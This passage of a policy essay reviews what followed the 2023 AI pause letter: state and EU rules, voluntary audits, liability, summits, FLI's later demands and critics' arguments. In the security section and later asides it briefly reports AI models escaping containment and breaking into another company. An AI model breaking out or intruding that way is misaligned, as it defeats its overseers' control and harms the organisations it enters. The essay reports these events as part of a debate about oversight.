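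These laws are binding, but they have opponents in Washington. Taft's *Executive Order 14148* notes that another Trump order, number 14365, targets state AI regulation in favour of a single national framework. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would revise it.

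The European Union has gone furthest. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments that took effect days earlier postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The postponement does not affect the rules for the most powerful models, which were the subject of FLI's letter.

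The Act also requires a form of compute tracking, which Aguirre left off his list. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. California's law uses a threshold ten times higher.

### Shared protocols and outside audits

FLI wanted the labs to follow one set of safety rules and outsiders to check that they did. The labs have instead written their own frameworks. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of the largest developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

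Two companies have since voluntarily given outside auditors access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope with each, can redact confidential information and can ask for delays.

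This is much more than any lab offered in 2023, and it may be the clearest progress on FLI's list. The auditors have access inside the companies that outside testers of a finished product lack. But the companies chose the auditors and agreed on the terms, and neither arrangement gives an auditor the power to stop a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that high-stakes AI outputs "must not be accepted entirely on the basis of institutional faith".

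*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), by five legislators behind the three state laws, called on all frontier labs to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The legislators want the labs to work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities. Aguirre had gone to lawmakers in 2024 because the companies would not restrain themselves. Two and a half years later, these lawmakers asked the companies to do so because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, though they added that such an agreement was no substitute for legislation.

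### Liability

The record on Aguirre's request for legal liability is mixed. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help victims prove that an AI system had caused their injury, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A broader EU law on defective products, adopted in 2024, partly fills the gap. It treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker must pay for the damage a defect causes, whether or not the maker was careless. The law gave member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt its rules nationally.

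Lawmakers have given more attention to deepfake pornography, the one harm Aguirre named, and have done most of what he wanted about it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gave online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The law covers the person who posts an image and the site that hosts it, but not the company whose model produced it. The EU has banned apps that undress people in photographs, and the ban has been in force since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

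The United States still has no comparable rule for the larger dangers on his list, and FLI now worries that existing protections could be weakened. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), FLI's director of policy, said that governments "absolutely must not" build a liability shield, a law that protects AI companies from being sued.

### Research money, disruption and security

Governments have put some public money into safety, mostly through institutes that test models. In 2023, Britain committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million for an equivalent body in March 2024, the month FLI published its retrospective. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about 25,000 times that amount on equipment and buildings that year. According to MeriTalk,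 the American institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI before Trump revoked Biden's order. It continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such testing is useful, but it is not quite the research FLI had in mind, which was about making models safe in the first place.

FLI's request for institutions to cope with disruption has made the least progress, partly because FLI never described what those institutions would be. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a union federation, is more specific in a supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It asks for stronger bargaining rights, worker-centred training and a say for workers in how companies develop AI.

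EU law requires cybersecurity protections for the largest models. In the US, the June executive order combines security work by the government with voluntary cooperation from developers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Aguirre wanted security standards to keep AI out of the hands of "bad actors". The break-in at Hugging Face showed a different need, to contain the models themselves, because in that case they got out on their own.

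### From summits to the United Nations

The summits that began at Bletchley continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi without producing a binding rule. The most relevant promise came in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Nine months later in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

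*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared at the UN in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", and Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Most of the leading labs are based in the US, so a treaty without it could do little to slow them.

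### How FLI's own request changed

On 22 October 2025, FLI published a Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for much more than a six-month pause. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. FLI counted about 65,000 signatures within weeks, more than twice as many as the 2023 letter had gathered in a year. People from both major US parties signed the statement, including Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

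The prohibition has no end date, so Altman's question to the senators about what happens after six months does not arise. It is also easier to support, since it threatens no existing product. But it is harder to enforce, because a regulator can at least estimate how much computation a training run uses, while nobody can say in advance which run will produce superintelligence. FLI also did not name a body that would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

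The second condition is easier to measure, and FLI has tried. In February 2026 it surveyed 1,004 likely American voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. FLI's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 69% agreed with the prohibition and 9% disagreed. Its headline result, that 80% prefer human control and 10% prefer fast and lightly regulated development, deserves less weight because the first option also included privacy, protection for children and company accountability. A respondent who cared about any one of these had a reason to choose it.

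FLI published the poll alongside the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which more than 900 prominent people and 313 organisations have signed. The declaration repeats the prohibition and adds dozens of other principles, on topics from chatbots that exploit children to legal personhood for AI. Several supply detail missing from Aguirre's 2024 list. Developers would need an independent review before building highly autonomous systems whose controllability is in doubt, and executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties. The declaration also says that developers must not design AI systems to improve themselves autonomously.

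That last principle became FLI's main demand in the autumn. On 24 September Aguirre asked every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement, to license AI systems before both development and release, and to bar companies that could not meet basic safety requirements from their markets. Four days later Brakel made a slightly weaker request, that countries press companies to "limit" recursive self-improvement until researchers had made it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that uses the chips themselves to check what a country or company is doing with them. It could support a future agreement between the United States and China, and would provide the means of verification that the 2023 letter had left out.

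Recursive self-improvement is in one way more practical to limit than superintelligence, because companies are already working towards it and inspectors could look for it. But there is no obvious line between an engineer who uses AI to write code and an AI system that builds its successor. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement, in the filing for its stock market listing, that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code. A strict limit would therefore disrupt Anthropic's current work, while a loose one might change very little.

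In June, Aguirre was encouraged by Anthropic's support for an option to pause. By 18 November, he and Tegmark had joined a group of public figures in signing a statement that called for curbs on the company's political influence. Aguirre said that if Anthropic was serious about safety, it should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and push for binding legislation requiring its competitors to do the same.

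## What critics say the letter did

### What the signatories wanted

Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". His main goal was "to legitimize this", so that people would feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

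Interviews from the spring of 2023 support his account, though he gave it after the pause had failed to happen, when a modest aim was convenient to remember. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

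They signed anyway because they thought AI was developing too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and FLI had personally invited many of the early signatories, so these answers are a poor guide to the views of the tens of thousands who signed later. The answers do show that some of the experts whose names gave the letter its authority endorsed a demand they did not expect anyone to meet. Several of the criticisms that followed concern this difference between what signatories asked for and what they expected.

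### Hype and distraction

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected on the first day that the letter fed the hype around AI, as Kahn reported. The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

The four responded that Friday with a joint statement, which Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes at length. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" misleads people into imagining a sentient being behind the text. They wanted attention on companies that were exploiting people and centralising power.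 In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that present harms were also deeply concerning and that the two kinds of work were "not mutually exclusive". On hype, it said it assumed that AI could match the best humans at almost any task, and sooner than many expected, but acknowledged that it might be wrong.

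Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, made the same case in more detail. Their article *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* matched each of FLI's fears with a current problem. FLI worried about floods of propaganda, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought the hard part of disinformation was distributing it and the real danger was careless use. For example, the news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. In response to FLI's question about automating all jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment and workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT, none of whom would benefit from a pause on new models.

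The critics have been right about propaganda so far, since recent studies show that AI can persuade people but not that it has flooded anyone's information channels. Their charge of hype is less convincing now. They wrote that larger models were no longer the main source of new capabilities and dismissed fears about loss of control as "sci-fi worries". FLI's description of AI may have exaggerated what GPT-4 could do, but it fits the models of 2026 much better.

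Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim of distraction directly in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different risks. The table shows only how people who read the extinction headlines and people in the control group rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

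| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Change in rating | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | February 2024 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | June 2024 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | June 2024 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | May 2024 | +0.36 | No |
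| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | June 2024 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | May 2024 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | June 2024 | +0.11 | No |

The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since some will look significant by chance. Only one result favours the critics, the drop in perceived impact in May, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. People in every group, including the control group, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

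That is too strong, because the experiments measured only what members of the public think after reading a few headlines. A survey respondent can rate every risk highly, but a minister who spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for labour law. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of AI doomsday, notes that existential risk was being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street. No experiment has measured what those discussions displaced. The critics get little support from what has happened since, though, because legislators have done much more about deepfake pornography, a present harm, than about liability for catastrophes.

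### Asking for too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of superintelligence, refused to sign for the opposite reason. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called a six-month moratorium better than none, but thought FLI was "asking for too little to solve it". With most technologies, engineers can learn from their failures and try again, but Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure with superintelligence would kill everyone, so developers would have to get it right on the first attempt. He wrote that the whole field "would be shut down tomorrow" if it were held to the engineering standards for an ordinary road bridge.

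Yudkowsky also argued that six months was far too short. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could take at least half as long.

Yoshua Bengio, who then led the research institute Mila, had conceded while defending the letter that six months would not be enough "but we have to start somewhere", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. This is a reasonable defence if a short pause leads to something longer. FLI has since moved towards Yudkowsky's position by proposing a prohibition on superintelligence.

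### Unworkable, or worse

Most critics in business thought FLI was asking for something impossible. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote on the first day that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that having them pause technologies they did not understand would be "awful innovation policy". Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said a pause would not solve the challenges (Pringle, 2023). "I don't really understand who they're saying could stop," he told Reuters, and he asked whether every country would agree to stop (Rigby, 2023).

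Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and of the AI company Inflection, went further. Prakash (2023), in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*, reports that he also called a blanket pause "anti-humanist", because AI could help with health and education. He argued that larger models could be safer, and that people would still be riding in carriages if they had refused to drive until seat belts were invented. Hoffman had a financial interest as an early investor in OpenAI, but the strength of his argument depends on whether AI is like cars, in that people survive the early accidents and learn from them. Yudkowsky denies that it is.

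Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, takes the risks of AI seriously but opposes a pause. Her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that a pause could make catastrophe more likely by confining safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, making a sudden jump in capabilities more likely, and pushing research underground or into countries with looser rules.

On the first, Belrose argues that researchers make AI safe by observing how it misbehaves and correcting it. Before 2020 they had no powerful models to study, and she thinks their theories from that period achieved little. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues instead that safety work takes time, and that developers need enough time at each stage before moving to the next. A pause wastes time once researchers have learned what they can from existing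 models, but it helps when new models arrive faster than anyone can study the old ones. 2026 looks more like the second situation, since OpenAI was still investigating a break-in by models it had already built.

Belrose's second argument concerns hardware. If a pause stops only training, chips keep improving, and developers can use all the accumulated progress at once when it ends. She expects chip performance per dollar to double every two and a half years, a 16-fold improvement over ten years. Over the six-month pause FLI requested in 2023, the same rate gives an improvement of only about 15%. Companies could also stockpile chips. The largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so six months of saved-up growth would allow a run twice as large as the last one. Gemini Ultra's training run was already more than twice as large as GPT-4's. The argument is therefore a serious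 objection to a pause of many years but a minor one to a six-month pause.

Her third argument is that research would move elsewhere. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies digital policy, repeated it when Anthropic called in June 2026 for an option to pause. The group argued that every government and company would have to take part, that each would gain by continuing in secret, and that nobody could enforce the agreement against a large country even if inspectors caught it cheating.

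A simple model shows how this works. Two developers each decide whether to pause or train, and the invented numbers are what the first developer gains:

| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **First developer trains** | 4 | 1 |

Training is worth one point more whatever the rival does. Both therefore train and get 1 each, although both would rather have 3.

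Verification can change this calculation. Suppose a developer who catches its rival training in secret immediately resumes its own work, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 4 to 1. If the chance of getting caught is p, the average payoff from cheating is 4 − 3p, which is less than the 3 from pausing honestly whenever p is above one third. The pause would therefore still hold even if inspectors missed many violations. It also wouldn't need a world government to punish cheats, because the other developer would do so by returning to training.

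The result depends on how much a lead is worth. If successful cheating brought 10 points instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch nearly four in five cheats. They would also have to be able to detect secret training. Tegmark told Albergotti that few companies make the necessary chips and that the largest computing sites use so much power that "You can detect it from space." Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that a small model could run on a 2020 laptop, where no inspector would find it. Both points are right, but FLI wanted to pause only the largest training runs.

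The Internet Governance Project also doubts that rivals would commit to a pause, a problem that better inspection would not solve. Getting rival states to commit was the obstacle when it tried to help create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. Two developers who are already training have no reason to stop first, and a government that does not believe in the danger may prefer a race to a joint pause. The group itself rejects the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful system. Tegmark expects governments to come to support a pause out of self-interest. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party would be terrified of a company whose AI could overthrow it.

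Belrose would be uneasy even if a global pause worked. In a debate with other researchers, she put the chance that such a pause would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40%, and the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 to 2%. Anyone who accepts those figures should oppose a pause. Yudkowsky would rate catastrophe as far likelier than tyranny, which explains most of their disagreement.

### The cost to credibility

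In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, from September 2023, Hoffman also accused the people who wrote the letter of "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity. He said this "hurts the cause" by losing them the trust of the developers they needed to persuade.

Some people suspected that Elon Musk, who had given FLI $10 million in 2015, was trying to slow down his competitors. Tegmark called this "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. However, Musk had incorporated his own AI company the same month the letter came out.

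Mowshowitz, who shares FLI's fears, declined to sign the letter in 2023 because he thought it deeply flawed, but he was glad it existed. In October 2025, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he wrote that he had been wrong to be glad. He argued that the letter had weakened the CAIS statement on extinction, which he considered much better. He added that opponents had for years used the letter as a "club" against anyone who warned about advanced AI, claiming that such people must want an immediate pause.

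The first charge is hard to confirm. The heads of the leading labs still signed the CAIS statement, so the letter did not scare them off, and Mowshowitz does not say what the statement would have achieved without the letter. There is better evidence that the letter gave opponents a way to attack later proposals. When FLI proposed its prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called it a "Stop AI" letter, although it covered only superintelligence. Mowshowitz signed the 2025 statement himself, so he objects to asking for a pause too early, not to strong demands in general.

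In their July 2026 statement, the employees of AI companies wrote about pacing development and avoided the word "pause". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz calls this wording one of the statement's key moves, along with asking for preparation instead of immediate action and leaving the worst dangers unstated. People could sign without believing it was time to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don’t want a pause".

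Dean Ball responded to both statements. He criticised FLI's 2025 proposal as counterproductive, partly because he could not see how research would continue under it. In 2026, he signed the employees' statement, saying that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. He clearly preferred this more modest request, but he had also joined OpenAI by then, and its models had just broken into another company, so the wording does not fully explain his different responses.

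The statement did little to disarm opponents. Mowshowitz writes that many of them ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down. The wording was also unclear. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. "Pacing" also lacks the plain meaning of "pause". It can cover anything from an international halt to a few weeks' delay at one company, and Amodei now uses it for a policy that excludes a pause.

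### Did the letter change policy or opinion?

Tegmark called the letter an overwhelming success because it started a public conversation, and mentioned the Senate hearings that followed. Axios credited it with helping to normalize expressing deep fears about AI, and noted that regulators from Europe to China had since hurried to finish their rules. But when the letter appeared, ChatGPT was less than four months old and GPT-4 was about a week old, and either could have led to the same hearings. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021. The executive order and the Bletchley summit also came after the letter, but the timing alone isn't evidence that the letter caused them.

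The case for the letter's influence is stronger where officials referred to it themselves. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published an open letter. It mentioned FLI's letter, rejected its more alarmist statements and agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. The members asked President Biden and the president of the European Commission to call a summit, and promised rules designed for general-purpose models. At the Senate hearing in May, Josh Hawley asked the witnesses about the pause. FLI also says that UNESCO used the letter to press governments on its ethics principles, though this is FLI's account and not UNESCO's.

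Politicians responded to the letter, but these references do not show that it changed any policy, since politicians who already wanted to act would also cite a letter that was in the news. The letter most plausibly influenced the European lawmakers, because the final Act contains rules for general-purpose models. However, EU governments had proposed covering such models in 2022, before the letter.

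Tegmark also told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter", and cited one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. A single poll taken afterwards cannot show a change. FLI's polling in 2025 found 64% support for its prohibition on superintelligence, but that was a different question, so the two figures do not show a trend either.

The Pew Research Center asked Americans the same question before and after the letter. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and by August 2023, 52% were. Opinion moved in the direction FLI wanted, but those eight months also included the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 and the CAIS statement, so the poll doesn't show how much of the change was due to the letter. Measuring that would have required polling people just before and just after the letter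 came out, or showing it to a random half of the sample. Hoes and Gilardi did something close to the second with their extinction headlines, which raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.
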